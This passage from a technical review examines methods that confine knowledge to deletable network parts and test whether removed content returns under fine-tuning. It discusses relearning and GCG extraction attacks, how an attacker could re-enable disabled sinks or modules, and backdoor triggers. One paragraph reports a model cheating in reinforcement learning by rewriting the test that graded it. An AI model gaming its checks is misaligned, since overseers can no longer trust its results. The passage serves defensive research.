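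Deeb and Roger's test suits pruned models well, because if held-out facts return after pruning, the surviving components must have stored them. The test is much less informative when components are only disabled. Deeb and Roger warn that it can miss facts hidden in separate parts of a model, and a model with a separate set of sink neurons for each document is close to that case. Fine-tuning on some documents would not switch on the disabled sinks for the others, so the model could pass the test even though its file still contained all the knowledge.

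## Dropout masks tied to the data, and the direct relearning test

In the experiments so far, capabilities often returned quickly, whether researchers had pruned an ordinary network or applied unlearning to a trained one. In both cases, gradient descent had determined where the capability was stored, and researchers had to locate it afterwards. Data-tied dropout sets the location in advance. If it works, a model should relearn deleted material no faster than a model never trained on it. Three studies developed the method between 2023 and 2026, but only the third fine-tuned a model after deletion to test what returned.

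### A set of neurons for each image

Maini and colleagues called their version example-tied dropout. In each layer of an image classifier, a fixed share of the neurons is on for every image. Each image also has a small set of its own, which is on only when the network trains on that image. After training, they switched off every image's own neurons at once, leaving only the always-on neurons.

On CIFAR-10, the network then reproduced only 3.1% of the wrong labels, but it also lost some accuracy on the correctly labelled training images.

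The 3.1% is better than it looks, because even a network that had never seen the wrong labels would match a few of them by chance. Each wrong label was picked at random from the nine incorrect classes, and after the cut the network misclassified 17.3% of new images. A network with the same error rate that had never seen the wrong labels should match about 17.3% ÷ 9 = 1.9% of them. The last column of the table gives this calculation for all three datasets that Maini and colleagues used.

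| Dataset | Wrong labels reproduced before the cut | After the cut | Expected by accident |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 99.3% | 3.1% | 1.9% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 99.6% | 1.4% | 1.2% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 100% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

So very little of the memorised material still affected the answers. As expected, most of the images treated as correctly labelled that the network no longer got right were ambiguous, unusual or wrongly labelled in the original dataset, so it had probably needed to memorise them. Accuracy on new CIFAR-10 images rose from 79.3% to 82.7%.

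The separation depended on the size of the always-on group, because a larger group learns more of what is useful but also memorises more. In one series of CIFAR-10 runs, Maini and colleagues raised the always-on share of each layer from 10% to 60%. The share of wrong labels retained after the cut rose from 2.8% to 6.9%, and accuracy on correctly labelled training images rose from 86.9% to 95.0%.

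Maini and colleagues did not retrain the network after this cut. The always-on neurons could still make a wrong label more likely without changing the network's answer, and fine-tuning might then restore the label quickly. An easy check would be to fine-tune the cut network on half of the wrong labels and test it on the other half. Random labels can't be inferred from each other, so a network with nothing left to recover should stay near 1.9% there.

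### Patterns that many examples share

Random wrong labels are an easy case for example-tied dropout because they share no pattern. In *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)*, Schoepf, Mozer (who also worked on the original method) and colleagues (2025) tested it on harder cases too. They corrupted 1,000 training images by either giving them random wrong labels, swapping the labels of two classes, or adding a small visual trigger to each image and labelling them all as the same class. An attacker might use such a trigger to control a classifier's answers.

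Example-tied dropout worked well on the random labels but failed on the trigger. All the triggered images share the same rule, so training on them reinforces it in the always-on neurons, just as training on ordinary images reinforces the shape of a frog. Switching off each image's own neurons therefore leaves the rule in place. Averaged over the three kinds of corruption, the network with those neurons switched off labeled 57% of the corrupted images correctly, compared with 35% for a network trained in the ordinary way.

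The same problem would arise with many capabilities a developer might want to delete. A method for making a toxin, for example, could appear in hundreds of documents, unlike a patient's blood type, which resembles a random label. If each document has its own neurons, the method will end up in the always-on neurons.

To remove shared patterns, Schoepf and colleagues gave all the known corrupted images the same mask. Their method, REM, adds new neurons to a finished network. It suppresses the corruption in the original neurons using NPO, the post-hoc method described earlier, and then trains the enlarged network on all the data. During training, the known corrupted images all switch on the same subset of the new neurons, which collects what they have in common. Finally, REM deletes the new neurons. In one run, the researchers had identified only half of the triggered images. The original neurons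 at first gave the attacker's label for 99.0% of the triggered images. After five epochs, this fell to about 10%, which is chance with ten classes.

This suggests that data-tied dropout can isolate a shared pattern if the examples that teach it share a mask. But someone has to know in advance at least some of the examples that belong together.

### Why sinks keep what other neurons lose

Ghosal and colleagues extended the method to language models in *Memorization Sinks*. They first asked why memorised text is hard to remove from an ordinary model. They trained a model with about 344 million weights on 20,000 short children's stories, plus another 100 stories repeated 128 times each. In a second version, they attached a string of random tokens to each repeated story. Two standard methods for finding and removing the responsible neurons reduced the model's general ability more when the memorised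 text was ordinary prose than when it included random strings.

They offer a theorem about a two-layer linear network as an explanation. Such a network can memorise an example in a separate direction, or by slightly shifting the many directions it already uses for everything else. From certain starting weights, gradient descent finds the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights. As with the dropout penalty, several small changes add less to that sum than one large change, if the existing weights are small enough to ignore. Training therefore spreads the memory across the existing directions even without dropout, which is another reason to expect copies in ordinary networks.

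The theory of sinks depends on interference from other documents. Suppose that, in every neuron that is on, each step on a document adds 1 to the score of a fact and each step on any other document subtracts 0.009. After 100 steps on the document and 10,000 on others, the always-on neurons have a score of 100 − 90 = 10. A sink that is on for one document in 80 takes part in only 125 of the 10,000 other steps, so its score is 100 − 1.1 = 98.9.

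The main theorem in *Memorization Sinks* puts an upper limit on how much the always-on neurons can contribute to the memorised answer and a lower limit on how much the sinks must contribute. The lower limit exceeds the upper one if the sinks are on rarely enough. The always-on neurons receive less gradient once the sinks supply the answer, which should also help, but the proof leaves this out because it treats the gradient from each repetition as roughly constant.

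The proof has a more serious gap for relearning, because it holds every neuron's incoming weights fixed and trains only the outgoing ones. In the earlier two-layer example, it limits how much of the read-out a ends up in the always-on neurons, but we can't tell from it whether those neurons learned a new feature b. A network could satisfy the theorem and still relearn quickly because the always-on neurons had kept the feature.

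### Dependence on the neurons to be deleted

Sinks are useful only if the rest of the network works without them. Ghosal and colleagues proved that restricting which data can update which neurons is not enough to guarantee this. Their co-adaptation theorem concerns gradient masking, in which the neurons meant for deletion are always on.

Suppose a designated neuron has memorised one document. Because documents overlap, the neuron also adds 0.3 to the output on ordinary text, where the right output is 1. The other neurons train with the designated neuron on, so they learn to supply only the remaining 0.7. Deleting the designated neuron leaves an output of 0.7, while a network that never saw the document would output 1. No information about the document has leaked into the other neurons in the usual sense, but they have adjusted to the designated neuron's output.

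Suppose the neuron is a sink that is on for only one document in 80. For the other 79, the other neurons have to produce the whole output. If the sink's contribution stays at 0.3, the average squared error is smallest when the other neurons supply 1 − 0.3/80, or about 0.996, so deleting the sink does almost no harm.

The theorem puts a lower limit on the difference between the cut network and one that never saw the document. The limit is proportional to

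N · γ · (1 − γ)ᴺ

where γ is the learning rate and N is the number of steps since the designated neuron last changed. Ghosal and colleagues take this to predict that the dependence grows with further training, as it did in their experiment. However, the expression grows only until N is about 1/γ, which is 100 steps for a learning rate of 0.01, and then shrinks towards zero. The real difference can stay large while the limit shrinks, as it does in the example above, so the theorem proves that there is some damage but not that the damage keeps growing.

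Data-tied dropout doesn't completely remove this dependence. A network always trains with some sinks on, and it may come to rely on having some on even if it doesn't rely on any particular sink. Schoepf and colleagues found that networks trained with example-tied dropout classified 88.0% of clean test images correctly, compared with 89.9% for ordinary networks. They attribute the difference to some of the extra neurons being on during training and none being on during use.

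### Repeated stories in larger models

In the small story-trained model, Ghosal and colleagues kept 70% of the neurons in each feed-forward block always on and used the rest as sinks. For each text, they switched on 30% of the sinks, chosen by the text's identification number. After they removed all the sinks, the loss on the repeated stories rose to about 66% of the loss of a model that had not memorised them. An ordinary model had a loss close to zero on them.

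The always-on neurons memorised the stories at first. Later in training, the loss without the sinks began to rise again, so these neurons were losing some of what they had stored, as the interference account predicts. Pruning the sinks after a short training run might therefore leave more of the memorised content behind than pruning them after a long one.

They then trained models with 360 million and 1.7 billion weights on one and two billion tokens. Most of this was general text, with 5,000 of the children's stories mixed in and repeated. With ordinary training, the loss on the repeated stories was about 200 times lower than on new stories of the same kind. Removing the sinks closed at least half of this gap at both sizes. The models still benefited from the repetition. With the sinks removed, they did about as well on new stories as ordinary models trained on the repeated data, and at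 least as well as models trained on each story once.

Pruning that closes half the gap in loss between memorised and new stories still leaves much of the memorised text in the model. Suppose the loss per token is 2 on new stories and 0.01 on memorised ones. If pruning raises the loss on memorised stories to 1, the model still gives the right token a typical probability of 37%, compared with 14% on a new story. The always-on neurons in these models must have kept much of the repeated text, so the theory of residual redundancy predicts that it will return quickly under fine-tuning. *Memorization Sinks* contains no relearning test and leaves resistance to adversarial extraction for later work.

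Two of the small-scale experiments show when the separation fails. When each text switched on 70% of the sinks instead of 30%, there was too much interference in the sinks, and they isolated the repeated text less well. The method still worked when a repeated story had the wrong identification number up to 10% of the time, but not when the number was wrong half the time. On the web, the same passage often appears on several sites with small changes. If each copy has its own identity, the model will store the passage in the always-on neurons, as it does shared knowledge.

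### A set of sinks for each source

*Memorization Sinks* removes all the sinks together, which would erase the specific content of every document. To remove one document's content and keep the rest, a developer needs to know which sinks belong to that document. Ghosal and colleagues (2026) therefore gave each source its own fixed mask and called the resulting models NULLs, short for natively unlearnable large language models. A source can be a document, a publisher or a group of documents on one topic.

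The Wikipedia model described earlier had about a billion weights and was trained on seven passes through the text. At inference, it compares the input with stored summaries of the source articles and switches on the sinks of the closest one. To forget an article, it switches on the next closest article's sinks instead. Unlike example-tied dropout, this keeps the number of active neurons the same as in training.

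They tested the model with fill-in-the-blank questions and measured a truth ratio, which is the probability of the right answer divided by the average probability of several plausible wrong ones, with the probabilities adjusted for answer length. They counted a fact as known if the ratio was above 1.

When an article's sinks were turned off, the ratio dropped close to zero for most facts found only in that article but hardly changed for facts that also appeared elsewhere. Some facts found only in that article survived, but a model retrained without the article could also predict them, presumably from related knowledge. When Ghosal and colleagues instead applied NPO or gradient ascent to an article, the model lost facts from similar articles about as fast as facts from the target article.

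On four general benchmarks, a NULLs model averaged 0.560 and an ordinary transformer of the same size averaged 0.555, a difference well within the margin of error.

These results show what the model can do immediately after pruning. Chen and colleagues' pruned Llama model also matched its comparison model at that point, but then relearned the forgotten answers much faster.

### Relearning the Harry Potter books

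For the relearning test, Ghosal and colleagues trained another model with a billion weights on 3.8 billion tokens. The training text combined C4, a large collection of web pages, with all seven Harry Potter books. They sorted C4 into 5,000 clusters by topic and treated the books as one more cluster, so all seven shared a single mask. They compared this model with one of the same size trained only on C4.

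They first checked that the cut had worked. With the Harry Potter sinks on, the model had a lower loss on the books than the comparator and a higher truth ratio on 200 questions about them. With those sinks off and the next closest cluster's sinks on, it matched the comparator on both measures. They also prompted the model with the opening of the first book, up to the words "were proud". With the sinks on, the continuation was clumsy but mentioned Hogwarts and Madame Maxime, neither of which was in the prompt. With the sinks off, the continuation was about a city council.

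They next searched for prompts that would make the model reproduce passages from the books. They used GCG, an automated method that repeatedly changes a prompt's tokens to make a chosen text more likely. The researchers divided the length of the reproduced passage by the length of the shortest prompt that produced it. If a five-token prompt produces 20 tokens, the ratio is 4, and most of the passage must have come from the model. With the sinks off, the ratios were similar to the comparator's. This makes it less likely that the other neurons held the text in a form that ordinary questions did not elicit.

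Finally, they fine-tuned the model on one part of the books with the Harry Potter sinks off, and tracked its loss on another part. The model had already been trained on the full books during pretraining. If the remaining weights still held traces of the books, fine-tuning on some passages should have lowered the loss on the others more than it did in the comparator, much as Hinton and Plaut's network recovered pairs that they had not retrained.

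It did not. The loss fell along nearly the same curve as the comparator's. In contrast, fine-tuning reversed NPO unlearning in an ordinary transformer within 10 steps.

The theory predicted this result for data-tied dropout. The experiment also goes further than the theorem, because it tests features as well as read-outs. If the always-on neurons or the attention heads had kept a useful feature that only the books could teach, the model should have relearned faster than the comparator. The attention heads could have kept such a feature because they had no masks and trained on every document. In this experiment, the pruned model seems to have had to learn the deleted capability from scratch.

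The comparison with the never-trained model supports this conclusion much better than the comparison with NPO, because NPO is among the easier methods to reverse. Xiao and colleagues' best method would have been a stronger baseline. There was also no control for the dropout itself. A model with equally sparse masks chosen at random, and the same number of neurons removed, would have shown whether tying the masks to the books made the difference.

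Average loss is also insensitive to leftover knowledge of the plot. Fine-tuning on any part of the books teaches a model their names, style and vocabulary, which probably account for most of the improvement. If one token in 200 depended on a plot detail, and leftover knowledge lowered the loss on those tokens from 4 to 2, the average loss would fall by only 0.01, which would be hard to see on a graph. Questions about the plot would have been more sensitive, but Ghosal and colleagues report truth ratios for such questions only before fine-tuning. They do not state how much text they used for fine-tuning, the learning rate, or how many sinks the books had.

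Data-tied dropout can remove a head start in relearning a subject, but it can't make the subject hard to learn, so relearning at the comparator's pace can still be quick. In *DETER*, a model of about the same size was pretrained on text with most of the medical documents filtered out. It needed only about 100,000 tokens of medical papers, roughly the length of one novel, to match an unfiltered model's loss on such papers.

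The evidence comes from one set of books and from models with a billion weights. Larger models have more room to store the same content in several places, and Maini and colleagues' networks leaked more when they had more always-on neurons. But the sinks in *Memorization Sinks* separated memorised text from general ability better in larger models than in smaller ones. It is unclear whether either trend would continue in models a hundred times larger.

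Ghosal and colleagues also tested only pretrained models. Developers normally then train a model to follow instructions and hold conversations, and they may use text that the model wrote. If the Harry Potter sinks were on while the model wrote that text, details from the books could appear in the new training data and end up in the always-on neurons. Ghosal and colleagues suggest that a penalty during this later training might keep each source's content in its sinks, but they have not tried one.

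### Disabled sinks are still in the file

Ghosal and colleagues kept the Harry Potter sinks off during the relearning test, so it measured only what the rest of the model had retained. As with any disabled component, someone with the model file could switch the sinks back on without any training.

An attacker could easily find the right sinks. The Wikipedia model generates each mask from the article's title, so anyone with the code and the title can regenerate it. The Harry Potter model has 5,001 sources, and an attacker could try each mask on a page of the first book and keep the one with the lowest loss. A developer could use secret identifiers instead of titles, but an attacker could probably still adjust the switches by gradient descent until the model predicted the page well.

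Disabling the sinks is enough when a company runs the model on its own computers and users see only the answers. If the company publishes the weights, it has to prune the sinks. The relearning result should still hold after pruning, because pruning removes everything that disabling removed, plus any sinks that the books share with the cluster used in their place. But Ghosal and colleagues describe pruning only as an option and report no results for it. Pruning would also remove some sinks that other sources need.

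The sizes of the Wikipedia model give an estimate of the cost. Each article uses 100 of the 8,000 sinks, or one in 80. Pruning one article takes only 1.25 sinks on average from any other, as noted earlier, but the losses accumulate. A given sink survives the pruning of one random article with probability 79/80, and the pruning of n random articles with probability (79/80)ⁿ. The share of the pool that n deletions empty is therefore

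1 − (79/80)ⁿ

| Articles pruned | Share of all sinks emptied | Sinks left to an average other article |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.25% | 98.8 |
| 10 | 11.8% | 88.2 |
| 55 | 49.9% | 50.1 |
| 100 | 71.6% | 28.4 |
| 400 | 99.3% | 0.7 |

These figures are calculated rather than measured. They imply that deleting 55 articles, fewer than one in 100,000, would empty half the pool for all six million.

Removing half of an article's sinks probably removes much of the content specific to that article. In a smaller experiment on a quarter of Wikipedia, Ghosal and colleagues varied the number of sinks per article while holding the degree of overlap constant. For facts found in only one article, the average truth ratio was about 5.8 with 250 sinks and about 1 with 50, where the model hardly preferred right answers to wrong ones. The model might do even worse on an article that trained with 100 sinks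 and then lost 50, because the remaining sinks were never trained to work without the others.

A larger pool would help, since with 80,000 sinks and still 100 per article, it would take about 554 deletions to empty half the pool. Ghosal and colleagues also found that when articles shared fewer sinks, the model remembered more facts and slightly less leaked into the always-on neurons. But the larger pool would require more than nine times as many neurons in each feed-forward block. A developer could instead retrain the damaged sinks on the articles to be kept, but one of the method's main advantages is that it needs no further training and no access to the old data.

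Deletion requests that don't match the sources remove the most unrelated knowledge. If a person named in 400 articles asks a developer to remove everything about them, pruning all 400 would empty more than 99% of the pool and delete almost every other article's specific facts. If the developer had grouped those articles into one source before training, pruning a single mask would have been enough. But developers can't group articles to suit requests that haven't arrived yet, and Ghosal and colleagues list requests that cut across sources as an open problem.

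## Modules trained by masking gradients and then deleted

Schoepf and colleagues' trigger experiment showed that giving each document its own sinks fails for a capability the model learns from many documents. Reserving one set of weights for all documents on a subject helps, but in data-tied dropout, those documents still train the rest of the network. Three methods published since 2024 reduce or stop this training by also masking gradients.

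### Routing virology into one region

*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler et al., 2024) introduced the earliest of these methods, Expand-Route-Ablate. It adds neurons to some layers of an untrained network. During training, it lowers the learning rate of those layers' original weights on chosen forget-set tokens, sometimes to zero or below, so that the new neurons do most of the learning. After training, it deletes the new neurons and briefly fine-tunes the model on the retain set.

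In their largest test, Cloud and colleagues trained a model with 0.7 billion weights and routed 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "influenza", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Those neurons were on for all text, so nothing in the training worked like dropout. Deleting them raised the loss on general text by 1.939, more than the 1.687 on virology text. The rest of the network had evidently come to depend on them, as Ghosal and colleagues' co-adaptation theorem predicts.

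They then fine-tuned the model for 32 steps on general text and for 20 steps on two virology texts. The loss on other virology text stayed 0.182 above its original level, compared with 0.032 for general text. Excluding the 20 routed tokens lowered the virology figure only to 0.171, so the model had lost more than the ability to predict those tokens.

This is weak evidence of durable removal. The model saw varied general text but only two virology texts, repeatedly, so general ability had a better chance to recover. The test also lacked a comparison model that had never been trained on virology. Results were less impressive in a smaller experiment that included such a comparison. Cloud and colleagues trained models with 28 million weights on children's stories and tried to remove what the models had learned from stories that mentioned trees or forests. After fine-tuning on 64 such stories,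 the model that had never seen any before recovered least. After correcting for the general damage Expand-Route-Ablate had done, they found its removal only about as durable as that of RMU, a method applied after training.

### A biology region in a Wikipedia model

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) combines gradient masking with a form of dropout. Its method, Selective Gradient Masking, reserves a few attention heads and neurons in every layer for the forget set. The label of the training text determines what happens to the reserved weights and the rest of the network.

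| Training text | Reserved weights | Other weights |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Labelled as forget data | On, and learning | On, but not learning |
| Labelled as retain data | Off | On, and learning |
| Unlabelled | On, and learning | On, and learning |

Switching the reserved weights off for labelled retain data is data-tied dropout. A small model shows why it helps. Suppose the right output on ordinary text is 1, the other weights contribute w₁ and the reserved weights contribute w₂. If both are always on, training from zero ends with 0.5 each, and deleting the reserved weights halves the output. If the reserved weights are off for a share p of the ordinary text, then

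expected loss = (1 − p)(1 − w₁ − w₂)² + p(1 − w₁)²

This is zero only when w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0, however small p is, though training takes longer to get there when p is small. Dropout therefore pushes general abilities out of the weights that will be deleted, as in Gomez and colleagues' targeted dropout. It does nothing to keep the forget set out of the other weights, so gradient masking has to do that.

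Shilov and colleagues tested the method on a model with 254 million weights trained on English Wikipedia. In each layer, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 neurons for biology. The forget set was the 3.7% of the text that came from articles an automatic classifier labelled as biology. They labelled a tenth of the remaining text as retain data and left the rest unlabelled, so p was 0.1 and the reserved weights were on for about 90% of the training text.

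For comparison, they trained one model without the biology articles (weak filtering) and another without the articles on biology, medicine, chemistry and the environment (strict filtering). They also applied RMU to an ordinary model. They then fine-tuned all the weights of each model on an equal mixture of biology and other text until its biology loss matched that of a model trained on everything.

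| Method | Steps needed | Biology tokens needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filtering | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filtering | 350 | 92 million |
| Selective Gradient Masking | 350 | 92 million |

Relearning biology thus took as long as teaching it to a model that had never seen the biology articles, and seven times as long as relearning it after RMU. The endpoint was demanding, because an attacker would need two thirds as many tokens to reach it as the full training set contained on biology, which was about 137 million. An attacker who wanted only part of the subject could stop much earlier.

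Deleting the reserved weights had slightly reduced the model's general ability, which might also have slowed its relearning of biology. Its loss on general topics matched that of an ordinary model trained with about 5% less computation. Shilov and colleagues therefore repeated the test with filtered models whose training they had stopped early, at the same general loss. The model trained with Selective Gradient Masking now took about as long to relearn biology as the weakly filtered model, and stayed ahead of the strictly filtered one for only about the first 100 steps. Its biology loss also fell faster than the weakly filtered model's at first, before the two curves met. They take this to mean that the method had removed some of the biology only superficially.

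The relearning result shows that little biology leaked into the rest of the network, but the model was also weak at biology before the deletion. With every weight on, its biology loss was what an ordinary model would reach with 85% less computation, and deletion raised that figure to 99%. The few reserved weights couldn't learn the subject well by themselves, and the other weights weren't allowed to learn from the biology articles.

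Shilov and colleagues also tried a looser version, with more reserved neurons, in which biology text could update the embeddings (the table that turns tokens into numbers) and the output weights of the feed-forward blocks. Its biology loss corresponded to training with 30% less computation before deletion and 88% less afterwards. This version learned biology much better than the stricter one and still lost most of it. Testing relearning on it would be more informative, but the relearning results are for the stricter version.

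### One module for each capability

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the approach to several capabilities at once. Their method, GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), adds small modules to each feed-forward block, one for each capability that a developer may want to remove. The output of the block is the masked sum from the start of this reference, Σᵢ mᵢ Eᵢ(x), where E₁ is the large core module, which is always on, and the other Eᵢ are the small modules. Two probabilities control the training:

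- On text about a capability, the core and that capability's module are both on. The module always learns from the text, and the core and the other shared weights learn from it with probability p_as.
- On general text, the core is on and learns. With probability p_cr, one small module picked at random is also on and learns.

The small modules are subject to data-tied dropout, and p_as controls the gradient masking. The main experiment used four small modules and a p_cr of 0.2, so each module was on for about 5% of the general text. The reserved weights in the Wikipedia model were on for 90% of the non-biology text.

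Roland and colleagues measure performance with a compute ratio. They record the loss of an ordinary model throughout its training and fit the curve

L(s) = A(s + s₀)^(−α)

where s is the number of training steps and A, s₀ and α are constants. Then they find the step at which the ordinary model reached the same loss as the model they are testing, and divide it by the ordinary model's total. If an ordinary model trains for 100,000 steps and reaches a virology loss of 2.5 at step 60,000, a model that finishes at 2.5 has a compute ratio of 0.6.

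Small differences in loss can look large on this scale, because loss falls slowly late in training. With α = 0.1 and s₀ = 0, a compute ratio of 0.6 means a loss only 5% higher than the ordinary model's. A comparison model never trained on virology also scores above zero, because general text teaches it to predict much of a virology paper.

For the relearning attack, Roland and colleagues fine-tuned each model for up to 200 passes over 512 sequences of text (about 0.5 million tokens) about a removed capability. They recorded the lowest loss on other text from the same subject. This attack is much weaker than the one on the Wikipedia model, and they say it represents an attacker with limited means.

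### Adapters that can be deleted

The strongest competitor tested against GRAM uses LoRA (low-rank adaptation) and needs no gradient masking during pretraining. LoRA is a common way to fine-tune a model with less memory and compute. It freezes each large weight matrix W and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, so the layer uses W + BA and training changes only B and A. In the 800-million-weight model, a typical W had 1,600 × 6,400 entries, or about 10 million. B had 128 columns and A had 128 rows, so together they had about 1 million entries.

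Roland and colleagues trained a model on general text only, froze it, and then trained a separate adapter for each capability on a mixture of general text and text about that capability. Deleting an adapter leaves exactly the model that existed before it was added. If the labels are right, that model has never been trained on the forget set, so it has no head start when fine-tuned on the deleted capability, and this holds without dropout or any theorem about interference.

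The first comparison of the methods used children's stories and models with 26 million weights. Four of the 48 story topics, such as alien encounters, served as removable capabilities. The attack in this experiment was 75 steps of fine-tuning on 128 sequences from each removed topic. The table gives compute ratios.

| Method | General text | Capabilities kept | Capabilities removed | Removed, after the attack |
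| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Filtering | 0.961 | 0.962 | 0.780 | 0.870 |
| GRAM | 0.938 | 0.952 | 0.766 | 0.855 |
| LoRA | 0.841 | 0.928 | 0.692 | 0.774 |
| MaxEnt | 0.961 | 0.934 | 0.840 | 0.983 |

The attack raised the score by 0.09 for both GRAM and filtering, so it restored GRAM's removed topics no faster than it taught them to models trained without them. After MaxEnt, a post-hoc method, it restored them almost completely. LoRA scored lower than filtering after the attack, but its base model was also weaker on general text, because it got only part of the total computation, which was the same for every method except filtering. The lower score therefore doesn't mean that LoRA erases more than filtering does.

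The main experiment used 800-million-weight models and more realistic subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. The training data included about 40 million tokens on each subject among 16 billion tokens of general text. GRAM and LoRA again scored about the same as filtering before and after the attack, while the attack mostly reversed the effect of MaxEnt. Filtering needed five training runs to produce what GRAM produced in one.

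GRAM's modules also combined better than LoRA adapters. With all four modules on, the model did as well on virology as with the virology module alone, while the LoRA model got worse on every subject when all its adapters were on. Roland and colleagues don't have a clear explanation for this.

A disabled GRAM module is as easy to restore as a disabled sink. When Roland and colleagues gradually raised a multiplier on the virology module's output from 0 to 1, the compute ratio on virology rose to about 0.98 and performance on general text didn't change, so the capability was clearly in the module. Deleting the module removes nothing from the others, because modules share no weights, unlike sinks drawn from a shared pool. But each module in this model had 49 million weights, so a separate module for each topic is practical with four subjects and impossible with six million articles.

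### Larger models

Roland and colleagues repeated the experiment at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights, increasing the training data in proportion. GRAM and LoRA stayed close to filtering at every size. For all three methods, the compute ratio on removed capabilities fell as the models grew, both before and after the attack.

Larger models resisted the attack better partly because of how the test was designed. The attacker always had 0.5 million tokens. That was more than a fifth of the roughly 2.4 million tokens per subject used to train the smallest model, but only about a five-hundredth of the nearly 250 million used for the 5-billion-weight model. Filtered models became harder to attack for the same reason, so the comparison between methods is still fair, but the trend isn't evidence that an attacker with a fixed goal would find large models harder to attack.

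The compute ratio compares each model with an ordinary model of the same size, so a falling ratio doesn't mean that a model is becoming less dangerous. Roland and colleagues point out that in absolute terms the larger models were still better than the smaller ones at the capabilities they had supposedly lost. The two largest sizes had only one training run each. Anthropic, which collaborated on the research, has not applied the method to its production models.

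### Masked gradients or dropout?

GRAM uses both mechanisms, so we can't determine from its results alone which one makes removal durable. But Roland and colleagues came close to answering this by varying the two probabilities separately in the children's-story models.

They first held p_cr at 0.5 and varied p_as. Text about a removable topic never updated the shared weights at p_as = 0 and always updated them at p_as = 1. Setting p_as to 1 therefore masked no gradients and left only the data-tied dropout.

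| p_as | General text | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed, after the attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 0.97 | 1.04 | 0.89 | 0.97 |

With dropout alone, the attack restored performance on the removed topics almost to the level of an ordinary model. Filtered models reached only 0.87 after the same attack. So in this experiment, most of the durability came from masking gradients. However, the attack raised the score by about the same amount in both rows. Without gradient masking, the shared weights had already kept much of the knowledge of each topic, which an ordinary test before the attack would have shown.

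They then held p_as at 0.3 and varied p_cr, where higher values weaken the dropout. At p_cr = 0, the small modules were always off for general text, and the model scored 0.98 on general text after their deletion. At p_cr = 1, one of them was always on, and the score fell to 0.79 because the core had come to rely on having a module there. The score on removed topics after the attack also fell, from 0.90 to 0.83, but this probably isn't better removal, because the model had become worse at general text too.

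Masking gradients kept the capability out of the shared weights, and dropout kept the shared weights working after the deletion. This is consistent with the small model above.

It fits less well with the Harry Potter experiment, in which no gradients were masked but knowledge of the books returned no faster than in the comparator. The material may explain the difference. Under the theory of sinks, other text must overwrite what the always-on neurons learn from the forget set. Thousands of unrelated web pages may well overwrite the names and events of a novel, but stories about pirates or birthdays are unlikely to overwrite the skill of writing about aliens, since they draw on much of the same skill. If so, data-tied dropout alone might be enough for specific facts but not for broad capabilities. Nobody has tested both methods on the same material.

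Shilov and colleagues tested two related variants of their method on Wikipedia. In one, biology text could update all the attention heads and the output weights of the feed-forward blocks, which they describe as close to *Memorization Sinks*. This variant did better on general text than the standard version, but at any given level of general ability, it had more biology knowledge after the deletion than the standard version or either filtered model. In the other, biology text ran through the reserved weights with the rest switched off, which is dropout in the other direction. This variant removed biology about as well as weak filtering but needed more training to reach the same general ability. They report no relearning tests for either variant.

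A later experiment, on behaviour rather than knowledge, also isolates the effect of masking. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model with 8 billion weights to combine given numbers into an arithmetic expression with a given value. The model could also earn the reward by cheating, for example by rewriting the test that checked its answer. They added two adapters to the model, and when a monitor detected cheating, they updated only one of them on that attempt. They also trained the model on separate coding problems with that adapter switched off, which is the part of the method that resembles dropout.

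Before the deletion, the model cheated on up to 38% of attempts by the method that the monitor could detect. After one of its two adapters was deleted, it almost never cheated by any method. When both adapters had learned from every attempt, the model still cheated about 22% of the time after the same adapter was deleted. Deleting a part removes little of a behaviour if nothing has steered the behaviour into that part. These figures were measured right after the deletion, so they don't show how quickly cheating would return with more training.

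### Forget data without a label

Nobody can label every document about virology on the web, so filtering misses the unlabeled ones and the model learns from them. Gradient masking can sometimes work despite the missing labels, through an effect that Cloud and colleagues call absorption.

Labelled virology text trains the virology module. When the model later trains on an unlabelled virology paper, the module is on and already predicts much of the text. The remaining error is small, so the rest of the network gets little gradient and learns little. For example, if the right output is 1 and the module already supplies 0.8, then under squared error the rest of the network gets a fifth of the gradient it would get with the module off.

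The module can absorb unlabelled text only when it is on, but the less often it is dropped out, the more the rest of the network may come to depend on it. Cloud and colleagues observed a failure of absorption in DEMix, which gives each subject its own module and runs only one at a time. Unlabelled forget stories went through the general module with the forget module off, and the general module learned from them in full, so DEMix removed the forget set only when every story in it had a label.

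Shilov and colleagues measured how much knowledge of the forget set escapes absorption. They trained a model with 64 million weights on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the forget set, and left a fifth of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, unlabeled. After the deletion, the model predicted Spanish as well as an ordinary model that had seen all the English but only 965,000 tokens of Spanish, so the leakage was about 0.7%. With filtering, leakage would be 100% by definition. Leakage fell steadily as model size increased from 8 million to 64 million weights, though these are all very small models.

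Shilov and colleagues checked the explanation by measuring gradients on Spanish text with no masking. As expected, the reserved weights changed much more in proportion to their size than the others did. But the other weights received updates of similar size from both languages, only slightly larger for English, which is hard to reconcile with such low leakage. They suggest that the direction of the updates matters as well as their size, but they did not measure the direction.

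Roland and colleagues removed half the labels from their realistic data and trained models with 400 million weights. On unlabelled text, GRAM ran and updated the core and all the modules together, while filtering and LoRA had to treat it as general text. After deletion, the compute ratio on the removed capabilities was 0.60 for GRAM and 0.85 for the other two. GRAM scored only slightly lower on general text, at 0.96 against 0.99. LoRA's guarantee depends on how complete the labels are, because its frozen base model has learned from every document that the labels missed.

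The 0.60 was measured before fine-tuning, so it doesn't show that the unlabelled material would be slow to return. Cloud and colleagues' children's-story experiment gives some evidence that it would be. When some labels were missing, Expand-Route-Ablate was more durable than filtering, even after fine-tuning on 64 forget stories. The method also harmed general performance, and the harm grew as more text was routed.

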